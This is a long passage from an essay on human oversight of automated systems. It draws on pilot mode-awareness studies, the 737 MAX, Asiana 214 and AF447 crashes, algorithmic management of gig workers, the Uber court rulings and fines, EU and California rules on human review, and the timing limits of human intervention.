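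A display can also make two different commands look alike. Sarter and Woods described a cockpit where the same window showed either a descent rate or a descent angle, depending on the mode. At 140 knots, an angle of 2.5 degrees means losing about 620 feet a minute. If the system is in the wrong mode, it treats the entry as 2,500 feet a minute, and the aircraft descends about four times as fast. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, attribute the crash at Mont Sainte-Odile in France to a confusion of this kind.

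Johnson and Pritchett (1995), in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, reproduced the error in a simulator. They asked twelve airline pilots to fly approaches using the angle mode, and during one approach an experimenter secretly triggered the descent-rate mode. Ten did not detect the high rate of descent before the aircraft had gone well off its path. The sample is small, but these were working pilots monitoring the approach on two kinds of display.

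### What pilots knew about their automation

Sarter and Woods wanted to know whether such confusions were rare lapses or signs of a wider lack of understanding, and studied pilots of the Boeing 737-300 in three ways. They first sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline, asking for specific times when the flight management system, the computer that plans and flies the route, had surprised them. Only 135 replied, and pilots who had been surprised were probably more likely to do so, so the survey shows what kinds of problem occurred better than how often. In 28 reports, pilots described mode changes they had not commanded. In another 25, they said they could not follow how the computer calculated its descent path.

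One crew's descent went wrong even though every system worked as its designers intended. The crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control stopped them at 29,000, and they did not change the cruise altitude in the computer. When they reached the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 to 190 knots while they worked out why. They then started the descent themselves, and the computer put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its planned path. The dive set off an alert at air traffic control and took the aircraft to its maximum speed.

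Next, Sarter watched ten crews in fifteen training sessions as they moved to this aircraft. The crews learned the routine procedures quickly, but even in the last sessions many could not explain how the parts of the system affected one another. A pilot might correctly describe what the automatic throttle does during a normal take-off but be unable to apply that knowledge to an abandoned one.

In the third study, twenty pilots each flew a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the aircraft in airline service, with an average of about 1,000 hours in computerized cockpits, and six were finishing their training. Fewer than six had trouble with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route, but the pilots did much worse in unusual situations.

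Before take-off, the researchers asked each pilot how to abort the take-off at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle pushes the levers forward again if the pilot only pulls them back, so the pilot must disconnect it first. Sixteen of the twenty pilots left out that step. Four gave the right answer at once, one of them only because he believed it was standard procedure. In a real emergency, the engines could have returned to take-off power while the other sixteen were braking.

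Later, the researchers simulated the loss of the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The display marks this by removing a pointer and two guidance bars, which attracts less attention than a light coming on. Although the pilots were looking directly at the display, some took several minutes to realize anything was wrong. The researchers did not time these delays precisely, but several minutes is most of a final approach.

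Experience helped with some things. Five of the six trainees entered a new target, such as an altitude, without activating a mode to reach it at least once, compared with two of the fourteen experienced pilots. But most of the serious gaps appeared in both groups. Sarter and Woods suggested that pilots settle on a few familiar methods that work, so they have little occasion to learn the rest.

These studies show convincingly that experienced pilots did not fully understand their automation. They are weaker evidence that poor feedback was the cause. Sarter and Woods named two causes, opaque displays and mistaken ideas about how the modes work. No comparison group flew the same hour with a better display. Some questions, such as the one about the abandoned take-off, tested what pilots remembered rather than what a display showed them.

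Boeing's own specialists accepted much of this diagnosis. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000), a presentation by a Boeing human-factors researcher, listed among the company's concerns that some mode changes happen without pilot input and that pilots had no clear guidance on how to monitor computerized cockpits. Mumaw considered better training a quicker remedy than better displays, because most of the aircraft that would be flying in the following years had already been designed. The Boeing 737 MAX shows how much depends on decisions about what pilots are allowed to see.

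### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed within five months. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Ejere on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered flight control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS.

Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, explain why Boeing added new software to the 737 MAX. The MAX needed larger engines, which did not fit under the wings of the old 737, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher up. This changed how the aircraft flew and made it easier for a pilot to raise the nose too far and risk a stall. Airlines wanted to avoid the cost of retraining their pilots, so Boeing wrote the software to make the MAX handle like the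 old 737.

MCAS relied on a small vane on the side of the nose that measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing. If the vane indicated too high an angle while a pilot was flying by hand, MCAS swivelled the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. A pilot could counter this with a switch on the control wheel. But if the vane still gave a high reading a few seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

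The aircraft had a vane on each side, but MCAS used only one on each flight. Mechanics had replaced the left vane of the Lion Air aircraft the day before the crash, and the replacement was out of calibration. According to *What The Lion Air Report Tells Us About MAX, Crew And Maintenance Errors* (2019), investigators thought errors at a repair company in Florida were the most likely cause. The software did not compare the false reading with the correct one from the other side.

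The Lion Air pilots had no way of knowing that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of the training for pilots moving to the MAX and the crew's operations manual did not mention it. The symptoms they could perceive were confusing. The captain's control column shook, which warns of a stall, and the speeds and altitudes on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. The NTSB's *Investigation of Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302* records that the crew told air traffic control they had problems with flight control and altitude. A wheel beside their knees turned whenever the stabilizer moved, but on a 737 it also turns often in normal flight. Boeing had intended the aircraft to display a message when the two vanes disagreed, which would have pointed to the cause, but the message did not work on this aircraft. After the accident, Indonesian investigators recommended that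 Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ensure that delivered aircraft "have intended system functionality", as quoted in AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond correctly to a malfunction within three seconds, even though they did not know about MCAS. The investigators rejected this assumption, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). They also found that Boeing's simulator tests had never included repeated MCAS activations like those on the Lion Air flight.

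The repetition matters because each correction seemed to work. The captain raised the nose more than twenty times, and each time the problem went away for a few seconds. About ten minutes into the flight he handed control to the first officer, who countered MCAS less strongly, and about a minute later the aircraft dived into the sea. (The ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*, a notice from Australia's investigators, puts the crash at about 13 minutes after take-off, whereas the trade article cited above gives a flight of 11 minutes.)

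The crew had several minutes, far more than three seconds, in which using the two switches that cut power to the stabilizer's motor would have saved them. The crew who flew the same aircraft the evening before had met the same fault, with a third pilot in the cockpit. They knew no more about MCAS than the crew who died, but they used the switches and reached Jakarta. Concealment therefore increased the time a crew needed to understand the fault, but did not make recovery impossible. Whether a crew found the answer came to depend on luck and on how many people were looking for it. The earlier crew's record of the defect was also incomplete, so the next crew did not get the best warning available.

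The Ethiopian accident fits less well with the view that concealment was the main problem, because Boeing and the FAA had by then told airlines how to respond to this fault. According to Ethiopia's preliminary report, the crew cut the power to the motor. But the aircraft was flying very fast, and the first officer reported that he could not move the stabilizer with the hand wheel. The crew apparently restored the power, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off. Knowing what the machine was doing was not enough, because the remedy worked only if the crew applied it before the forces on the tail grew too large.

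### Whether Boeing meant MCAS to be invisible

Skraaning and colleagues, who work on nuclear control rooms with the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, see the MAX as the failure of a deliberate design philosophy. They point out that engineers use "transparency" for two opposite aims. In the first, which they call seeing-into transparency, the operator can observe the automation's goals, activity and limits. In the second, seeing-through transparency, the automation works so smoothly that the operator does not notice it and seems to act directly on the task. Boeing chose the second for MCAS, assuming the system would never fail in a way that required a pilot's help.

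The evidence comes mostly from documents. Early in the design, Boeing considered a light to show that MCAS had failed, though not that it had activated. It later merged this light with one for a related system. In an email to the regulator, Boeing asked to remove MCAS from the manual and the training material. The minutes of a Boeing meeting record a warning that presenting MCAS as a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact".

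These documents leave little doubt that Boeing chose to keep MCAS out of the manuals, and they suggest that cost was a reason. They are less clear about the design of the cockpit. Skraaning and colleagues allow that the designers may also have worried about giving pilots too many indications of systems they were not expected to operate, which is a reasonable concern.

They also accept that invisible automation is sometimes acceptable. Electronic stability control in cars automatically brakes individual wheels during a skid, and it saves thousands of lives a year. A display explaining each intervention would only distract a driver who is trying to steer. They speculate that even an invisible MCAS might have been safe if it had used several sensors, if maintenance had been more reliable and if other warnings had not overloaded the pilots.

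This comparison suggests that concealment is acceptable when a system acts briefly and the person using it has no better response, as with a car's stability control. MCAS, however, could act repeatedly on one false reading, and the safety of the aircraft then depended on the pilots intervening. It is unreasonable to rely on people as the last safeguard against a system without telling them it exists.

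### A protection that had stopped and a sudden handover

The automation in the MAX acted when it should not have, whereas Asiana Airlines flight 214 crashed because the automation had stopped doing something the pilot was relying on. The Boeing 777 struck a sea wall short of the runway at San Francisco on 6 July 2013, killing three of the 307 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report traces the plane's loss of speed to events less than two minutes before the crash.

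The aircraft was too high, so the pilot, a captain new to the 777, selected level change mode to descend. But the crew had already set the higher altitude needed for an abandoned landing, and the aircraft began to climb towards it. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which put the automatic throttle into a mode called "hold". In this mode, it leaves the levers where the pilot has put them. He believed the automatic throttle would still prevent the aircraft from flying too slowly, as it does in most other modes. The display showed the word "hold", but nothing indicated that the protection no longer applied. The speed fell well below the target of 137 knots, and a warning sounded about eleven seconds before impact, too late for the engines to accelerate the aircraft.

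On Air France flight 447, the crew knew exactly when they lost the automation. The Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic at night on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected with a warning sound, and then the automatic thrust disconnected. The flight controls changed to a mode without the usual stall protection. The pilot at the controls raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed, stalled and fell into the sea about four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected. All 228 people on board died.

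The final report of the BEA, the French accident investigation authority, describes a crew who never understood that they had stalled, although a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The warning then became misleading. It stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid, and it returned when the pilot correctly lowered the nose and the readings became valid again.

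A visible moment of handover is therefore not enough. The Air France pilots learned at once that they were in control, but they had to work out why, and which protections they had lost, while flying by hand at high altitude, which they had little practice doing. The Asiana pilot at San Francisco had no signal that he needed to take over. A louder announcement of the mode might have saved the Asiana flight, but it would have added another alert to the many that confused the Air France crew.

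### Whether the crews should have noticed

In most of these accidents, the decisive information was somewhere in the cockpit. Each Asiana pilot had an airspeed indicator in front of them, and the Safety Board included inadequate monitoring of airspeed in its probable cause. Indonesian investigators cited a lack of proper pilot training as a major factor in the Lion Air crash, alongside design faults, according to DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019). Someone who blames human attention can fairly question whether a better display would help crews who do not look at the one they have.

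Gouraud and colleagues cite two kinds of evidence for this objection. First, Mosier and colleagues examined American incident reports that suggested over-reliance on automation and found a probable lapse of vigilance in 77% of them. Dekker and Hollnagel's objection to inferring complacency from the lapse applies to this figure too. Second, Casner and Schooler studied what pilots think about while the automation flies. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, eighteen experienced pilots flew an arrival into New York in a 747 simulator. When the automation was doing more of the work and they had nothing to do, they were more likely to think about unrelated matters than to plan the rest of the flight.

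Norman had anticipated the objection. He agreed that the information was technically available in his own cases, since the control wheel did turn, but nothing drew anyone's attention to it. A slowly turning wheel is one of hundreds of things a pilot could be watching. Sarter and Woods added that pilots cannot scan every label continuously. They look at a label when they expect it to change, so even a conscientious pilot has no reason to look when a mode changes unexpectedly.

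This reply is strong for mode changes like the one at Bangalore and weak for airspeed on a final approach, which every pilot learns to watch whatever the automation is doing. Even there, the two explanations may support each other. In a later essay, Norman wrote that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there", because people who supervise a machine that nearly always works become complacent. The Asiana pilot probably gave the airspeed less attention because he falsely believed that the throttle was in a mode that would control it.

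The label investigators choose affects who has to change. AeroSafety World (2010), reporting a survey of pilots at an American airline, classed failing to notice the mode after reprogramming the computer as "distraction complacency", which directs attention to the pilot. By contrast, Skraaning and Jamieson (2024), in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, argue that researchers have defined automation failure too narrowly, and use three aviation events to show what the narrow definition leaves out. The MAX illustrates the difficulty, since the sensor was faulty but MCAS responded to it as programmed. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, replied that a wider definition is also risky. Whether people blame "automation" and inspect the technology or blame "human performance" and inspect the operator's training, they may overlook the organizations that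 knew about a hazard and accepted it.

KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian committee's final report on Lion Air 610, analyzes the crew's training, workload and coordination, the maintenance of the vane, and Boeing's assumptions about how quickly pilots would react. It makes recommendations to seven organizations, including the airline, the repair company, Boeing and the FAA. Examining several factors in this way is better than asking whether the crew or the machine was at fault, because each failure was necessary to the accident or made it more likely.

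### What aviation authorities concluded

Regulators knew about these problems long before the MAX. An FAA team reviewed the interfaces between crews and automated cockpits in 1996, and Mumaw cited its report as evidence that pilots sometimes lose track of what they have told the automation to do. By 2013, training had improved and pilots were more familiar with the automation, but an FAA-sponsored working group found that they still had trouble selecting and understanding modes. It also found that they sometimes relied too much on automated systems and hesitated to intervene.

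Regulators have responded to both explanations. To improve design, an American certification rule that took effect in 2013, similar to one Europe already had, requires cockpit equipment to behave in a way that is "predictable and unambiguous" to the crew and to let them intervene. Aircraft types approved earlier do not have to meet the rule, which is a serious limitation because the industry keeps designs in production for decades. To improve attention, American airlines have had to train pilots specifically in monitoring since 2019. In 2022 the FAA also issued voluntary guidance on flight-path management, asking airlines to teach manual flying, monitoring and the use of automation as parts of one skill.

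The FAA required changes to the MAX before letting it fly again in the United States in November 2020. MCAS now compares both vanes and does not activate if they disagree substantially. It acts only once for each high reading, and the pilot can always overcome it by pulling on the control column. The message about disagreeing vanes now works on every aircraft, and pilots must train for the fault in a simulator. Most of these changes limit what MCAS can do, and only the message and the training make its behavior easier to see. The FAA therefore relied more on making a failure survivable than on pilots diagnosing it.

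Manufacturers had proposed letting one pilot rest during the cruise while the other flew alone with the automation. In 2025 a study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency concluded that, with present cockpits, nobody could adequately show this to be as safe as having two pilots on duty. The unsolved problems included a pilot becoming incapacitated or falling asleep unnoticed, and the loss of a colleague to cross-check what the other pilot and the automation are doing.

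## The view that people comply because they cannot contest the decision: evidence from algorithmic management

Many people who take instructions from software at work cannot override it the way a pilot can disconnect an autopilot. A courier may know that the route in her app is slower than the one she would choose, and follow it anyway because leaving it lowers the score that determines how many deliveries she gets next week. She has checked the advice and correctly judged it to be wrong, but she complies because disagreeing would cost her money and change nothing. An observer who records only what she does could mistake this for automation bias.

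Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, rate, pay, discipline or dismiss workers. *Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) reviews research on it from several disciplines and draws on labour process theory, which treats the workplace as a contest between employers who want more effort and workers who want to keep some control. On this theory, an employer may benefit from poor feedback, because workers cannot easily dispute a score if they don't know how the software produced it. Norman, by contrast, regarded poor feedback as a design fault that everyone would like to fix.

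The two explanations call for different remedies. Training the courier to be more sceptical would achieve nothing, because she is already sceptical. Her compliance would look like what Jovchevski and colleagues call strong automation bias unless somebody asked her why she followed a route she knew was slower.

### How software removes the chance to object

Kellogg and colleagues found that employers use algorithms in six ways. Employers direct workers by recommending some actions and restricting others, evaluate them by recording and rating what they do, and discipline them by rewarding some and replacing others.

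Restriction often means that workers must commit before they have the information they need. Rosenblat and Stark found that the Uber app did not show a passenger's destination until the driver accepted the trip, so drivers could not judge beforehand whether it would pay. Uber and Lyft also assigned drivers their next trip before the current one ended. Drivers could pause this feature, but it restarted once they logged back in and accepted another trip.

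Warehouse workers' dependence on software can look like trust in it. Amazon's software assigned goods to whichever shelf had space, so similar items were no longer near one another. Workers could not rely on their own knowledge to find items, and when the software failed they had no other way to find them. They followed its directions because they had no alternative, whatever they thought of its reliability.

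At another large warehouse, a handheld scanner recorded details such as a worker's lateness and the time spent searching a bin that did not contain the right item. Software turned these records into a score, and a persistently low score alerted a manager to redirect the worker. Such a manager sees the low score but may not know that somebody else stocked the bin wrongly. She can ask the worker, but ignoring an alert could be risky for her too if her own superiors see the same scores.

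The clearest case of compliance without trust comes from Pachidi and colleagues' study of a telecommunications company. Software there recommended which customers salespeople should approach but did not show the reasons. The salespeople earned commission and often disagreed with the recommendations, so they only pretended to follow them. The company eventually fired many of the salespeople.

People with more secure authority behaved differently. Christin found that judges and prosecutors who disliked opaque risk scores ignored them in their daily work or criticized them openly. Fashion buyers adapted a program's recommendations to fit their own experience. This is the pattern one would expect if deference depends on power, but judges and salespeople differ in many ways besides job security, and no study assigned the same software to people with more and less authority.

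There is less evidence on line managers. Kessinger and Kellogg found that managers at a digital marketing agency softened the effects of automated evaluation by talking through the results with their staff, which reduced stress and helped people learn. Many online platforms have no manager to do this. Kellogg and colleagues consider this a key difference from older bureaucracies, where rules could be harsh but workers could appeal to a person with some discretion to make exceptions. They write that workers under algorithmic management often have no procedure for seeing or challenging a decision.

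### Workers who evade and game the software

If workers comply only because they have to, they should avoid complying when they can, and field studies have found many who do. Lee and colleagues reported that Uber drivers switched off the app in certain neighbourhoods, waited in residential areas to avoid passengers from bars, and logged off often to avoid long trips. Some Airbnb hosts who wanted long stays learned that the platform could penalize them for declining short ones, so they set filters that excluded short-stay guests without a penalty. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, ran their own scripts to alert them to suitable work.

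This behaviour is hard to reconcile with over-trust, since people who trust a system have little reason to outwit it. But it also rules out the strongest form of the power explanation, in which workers can do nothing. Ferrari and Graham, of the Fairwork research project, likewise argue that platforms' algorithmic power over workers has limits.

Most of these tactics work before the software makes a decision, by changing the data it receives or by keeping the worker out of its reach. They rarely reverse a decision, so workers who want one reversed may have to ask a person instead, as sellers on one online marketplace did when they asked buyers to withdraw bad reviews. Some tactics also cost workers income. Contractors on another platform offered to work without pay in exchange for good ratings.

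Collective bargaining has achieved more in at least one case. UPS drivers negotiated a union agreement that required the company to state in their contracts that it tracked them. UPS could not track them secretly or discipline them based on data alone. The agreement gave drivers a right to object that did not depend on each driver's skill at avoiding the software.

Not everyone experiences these systems as oppressive. Cameron found that some Uber drivers felt independent because they could make choices at each stage of the work. Corporaal and colleagues found that employers who settled disputes through personal relationships could follow due process less closely than employers who used algorithms. A human boss therefore does not guarantee a fair hearing, and employers can build an appeal process into the software. Whether workers can contest a decision depends on how the employer arranges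 the work, which varies even among employers using similar technology.

Inattention cannot explain the courier's slow route, but none of these studies measured what share of compliance comes from lack of power. A study could test this by letting workers overrule the software without penalty and counting how many still followed it when it was wrong. The laboratory experiments on automation bias come close to this. Skitka's students usually followed the automated aid's wrong advice even though they had no job to lose by ignoring it, so lack of power cannot explain their errors.

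### One dismissal, stage by stage

Avoiding the software no longer helps a worker once the company has closed their account. A hypothetical driver's case could go through stages like those in the lawsuits that drivers brought against Uber and Ola, a rival ride service.

On Monday afternoon she drives a passenger the long way round because the usual road is closed. The app records her position throughout. She knows when the trip happened and probably knows that the app was tracking her, but she doesn't know that the detour will count against her. No human reviewer is involved yet.

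That night a program combines this trip with earlier ones and calculates a 78% probability that she is inflating fares, but nothing changes on her phone. Real drivers have had to go to court to find out about such scores. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the appeal in the Ola case, lists a "fraud probability score" among the data they asked for. The company's records may show the minute the program produced the score, but a reviewer will see the score only if the company's procedure sends the case for review.

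On Wednesday a second detour raises the figure to 81%. The company's program suspends drivers at 80%, so the detour triggers her suspension. The driver does not know that the limit exists or that she was close to it. A warning on Tuesday would have given her a reason to photograph the road closure.

Dismissals for low ratings are even harder to date. Suppose a platform removes drivers whose average over their last 100 ratings falls below 4.60, and one driver's average is 4.61. A passenger gives her one star, which replaces an old five-star rating and lowers her average to 4.57. As Kellogg and colleagues point out, customers often leave a rating only when they next open the app, so the delay between a trip and its rating is unpredictable. The passenger may have travelled with her ten days earlier. Neither she nor a reviewer who sees only the average can tell which trip led to her dismissal.

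At five o'clock on Thursday morning, the program blocks the driver's account. This is the first event she can observe, and she discovers it when she tries to start work. A reviewer who receives the case only now can see exactly when the program blocked her and can reopen the account, but can no longer prevent her from losing Thursday's fares.

The message explaining the block may not help a driver contest it. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's ruling in a case brought by four drivers, Uber told three of them that they had committed fraud but gave no specific details. It told all four that the decision was final. A driver who does not know which trips are in question cannot look for evidence about them, and the evidence becomes harder to find as days pass.

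The driver asks for a review on Thursday, and an employee opens the case the following Monday. He has her score and a map of both detours, and he knows the detours are the problem, but he won't know about the closed road unless he asks her or searches old traffic notices. The driver could explain why she took the detours, but she doesn't know that they are the problem. If the two never speak, even a conscientious reviewer may well confirm the mistake.

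Some reviews do not need such a conversation. Uber required drivers to upload photographs of themselves, which software compared with the picture on record. When the software could not confirm a match, for example because a driver had shaved off his beard, online pieceworkers compared the photographs. This is a sensible use of remote reviewers because the photographs contain the information they need, whereas the record of a detour does not show why the driver took it.

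### What the courts and regulators found

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids companies from letting software alone make decisions that have major effects on people. A dismissal can therefore break this rule if the human review was only a formality.

In March 2021, the Amsterdam District Court ruled on two cases against Uber and one against Ola. It ordered Ola to explain the logic of a fully automated decision. According to the legal scholars van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), no Dutch court had recognized a right to such an explanation before. But the drivers whom Uber had dismissed for fraud lost their case. Uber told the court that its software only raised a suspicion, which a specialized team investigated, and that two team members had to agree before Uber closed an account. The law firm De Clercq reports that the court relied on this explanation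 in finding that there had been "meaningful human intervention".

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion about the same team in Kraków. According to WageIndicator, the court found that Uber had not shown that the team played more than a symbolic part in the decisions. Nobody had spoken to the drivers before Uber dismissed them. The court held that a review counts only if the reviewer can change the decision. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records that the court also rejected trade secrecy as a reason for withholding information that drivers needed to understand an algorithmic decision.

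The court issued two other rulings that day, one on Ola and one on the data behind Uber's matching of drivers to passengers, prices and ratings. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on all three rulings, Metikoš (2023) concludes that the court granted most of the drivers' requests for information.

The drivers did not get that information quickly after they won. In October 2023, in a case concerning two drivers, one from Portugal and one from the United Kingdom, the district court found that Uber had still not complied and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties. Each further day of delay would cost Uber another €4,000, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023).

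The appeal ruling supports the view that a company can have human reviewers without giving workers a real chance to contest a decision. It is weaker evidence of why such a review fails, because the court assessed what Uber had proved and did not observe the reviewers' work. The reviewers may have trusted the software too much, had too little time, or lacked the authority to disagree.

Requiring two employees to agree also offers less protection than it seems to. Suppose each confirms 20% of false alarms. If they judge independently, both will confirm only 4%. But employees who read the same file and follow the same protocol will tend to make the same mistakes, so the figure could be close to 20%.

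In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over a separate complaint that a French human rights association had made for more than 170 drivers. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French data protection authority, CNIL, Uber's systems temporarily suspended drivers on suspicion of fraud, and suspended or permanently removed drivers with low ratings, with a "complete absence of human intervention". Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, said of the drivers, "From one moment to the next they no longer had any income."

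Uber disputes much of this and plans to appeal. According to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it has never automated a permanent removal. It also says the fine is disproportionate because Uber removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The decision concerns conduct from 2018 to 2022, so it is not evidence of how Uber treats drivers now.

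If the authority is right, these cases differ from experiments on automation bias because there was no supervisor who could stop paying attention or trust the system too much. Only the drivers could have noticed an error, and they learned of the decision when their income stopped.

### Duties of human review in the EU

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, deals with this situation more specifically than the GDPR. It covers people who find work through digital platforms, such as drivers and couriers. *A window of opportunity at risk*, an analysis of Germany's plans for the Directive, explains that a human must make or review any decision that significantly affects working conditions.

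Article 10 requires a human being to make the most serious decisions, those to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account, rather than only review them afterwards. Platforms must also employ enough people to oversee their automated systems, and give them the training and authority to override a decision. Platforms may not dismiss or punish them for doing so. This protection matters because a reviewer who fears for her job may be no freer to disagree with the software than the driver is.

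Article 11 gives workers a right to an explanation. If a platform suspends or closes an account, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it, or pay compensation if correction is impossible.

Under these rules, a person would have to decide before the invented driver's account closed on Thursday morning, and the driver would learn that day which trips were in question. She would still have no right to object in advance. If she asked for a review that day, she could wait two weeks for an answer and might earn nothing from the platform in the meantime. A person who approved every suspension the software proposed would also satisfy the wording of Article 10, just as Uber's team satisfied the district court in 2021.

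Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law (Ius Laboris, *EU Platform Work Directive*, 2026), and some will probably be late. In August, Szabová (2026) described progress across the EU as slow in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*. By then, the Czech Republic had published a draft law but expected its main provisions to apply only from 1 January 2027. Germany's government was still drafting its law in May, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026).

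### California's law on dismissal by software

California approved Senate Bill 947, a law on the same problem, on 30 September 2026, effective 1 July 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier version in 2025, objecting in part that it would impose "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even harmless tools, HR Dive reported. The law firm Fisher Phillips (2026) notes that the new bill therefore dropped a duty to warn workers before using such a system and kept only a duty to inform them afterwards.

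The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) forbids an employer to "rely solely" on an automated decision system when disciplining or dismissing someone. An employer that relies primarily on the system must direct a person to corroborate the result, and may not use the result if that person finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, or if nobody can corroborate it. On paper, a reviewer who is not convinced by the result can therefore block its use.

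The law's weakness is that a reviewer can corroborate the system's result with the same data that produced it, instead of using personnel files, witness interviews or a supervisor's evaluation. In the invented case, a reviewer could look at the map of the detours, agree that the driver had taken them, and treat the finding of fraud as corroborated. The law doesn't require the reviewer to speak to the worker or to be independent of the manager who wants the dismissal, and it doesn't say how long a review should take.

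Much will also depend on the word "primarily", which the law does not define. An employer could argue that the software was only one factor among several and that the duty to corroborate did not apply. The law partly addresses this by shifting the burden of proof to the employer once someone has shown that it used such a system. The employer must then prove either that it did not rely primarily on the output or that it followed the rules. That would have mattered in Amsterdam, where the first court ruled against the drivers because it accepted Uber's description of its own procedure. The civil penalty is only $500 per violation, but courts can also grant injunctions and punitive damages.

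It is unclear how much the law will help ride-service drivers. The version that the California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement (2026) considered in April covered "deactivation" as well as discipline and termination. In the final text, the main duties mention only discipline and termination, and deactivation appears only in the clause on the burden of proof. The law protects employees, and many platforms classify their workers as independent contractors. But the law's broad definition of employing someone includes engaging them or permitting them to work, so courts may have to decide who is covered.

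Workers whom the law covers will receive a written notice when the employer tells them of the decision. It must say that the employer relied primarily on an automated system, that a person corroborated the result, and whom to contact. The worker can then request a description of her data that the system used. The notice does not have to give the dates of the software's result or the human review, so a dismissed worker may be unable to tell whether anyone looked at her case before the employer decided.

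## The view that people should be left out of decisions too fast for them

Laws that require a person to review a dismissal depend on the reviewer finishing before the harm becomes irreversible. This is realistic when an employer can wait a few days, but not when a reactor is overheating or two aircraft will collide in half a minute. Many engineers and safety regulators who deal with systems for such emergencies argue that people should decide in advance what the machine may do, test it thoroughly, and then stay out of its individual decisions.

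On this view, a human veto over a very fast decision can do harm. If the machine waits for approval, the delay may cause the accident that the machine exists to prevent. If it does not wait, the supervisor cannot use her veto in time, while everyone else may assume that somebody is in control. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column carried by The Straits Times, makes this point about war. When software cuts the time for choosing a target from hours to minutes or seconds, it is doubtful how much control the person approving the strike has. The column concludes that an illusion of control can be more dangerous than its clear absence. It also uses Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who is blamed when a system she could not really control goes wrong, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

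### Comparing time available with time required

The time available runs from the first visible sign of a problem to the point of no return. The time required is how long a person needs to notice the sign, understand it and act. A person can realistically be responsible for the decision only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act + margin < time available.

*Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, guidance that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 2007, uses almost the same quantities. It covers what power station staff do by hand outside the control room after a fire. The time to act includes fetching tools, walking to the equipment, operating it and checking that the action worked.

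Under the guidance, the formula needs a margin because an action must be reliable as well as feasible. An action is feasible if a crew can complete it in the time available, and one success in three attempts would be enough to show that. It is reliable only if different crews can do it repeatedly, under varying conditions, with a high success rate. A drill in calm conditions does not include the smoke, locked doors, stiff valves and frightened colleagues of a real fire, so the NRC wants extra time to allow for them.

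The Salem Unit 2 reactor in New Jersey shows how the comparison works for a slow system. After a small leak of reactor coolant, operators had to switch the emergency cooling from a storage tank to recirculated water before the tank ran low. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997), the plant's owner assumed they would have 11.3 minutes. Suppose the switch takes ten manual steps of 45 seconds each, or 7.5 minutes. If the crew needs one minute to notice the alarm and another to understand it, it needs 9.5 minutes in total, which leaves a margin of 1.8 minutes.

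Now suppose a valve fails to close and the crew has to take three more steps. These add 2.25 minutes, so the crew finishes after 11.75 minutes, about half a minute too late. The number and length of the steps are invented, but the NRC criticized the real plan for a similar reason. The plant's simulator could not reproduce the failure of one important valve, and the owner's trials had not allowed for the extra work that failure would cause or for crew mistakes.

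Suppose a fighter pilot is in a steep dive, and a warning sounds three seconds before the last moment at which she could pull up and avoid the ground. She needs one second to notice the warning, two to work out which way up the aircraft is, and half a second to move the stick. That takes 3.5 seconds, which is too long even without a safety margin. An automatic system could begin the recovery in time, but if it needed her permission first, she would take most of those 3.5 seconds to answer.

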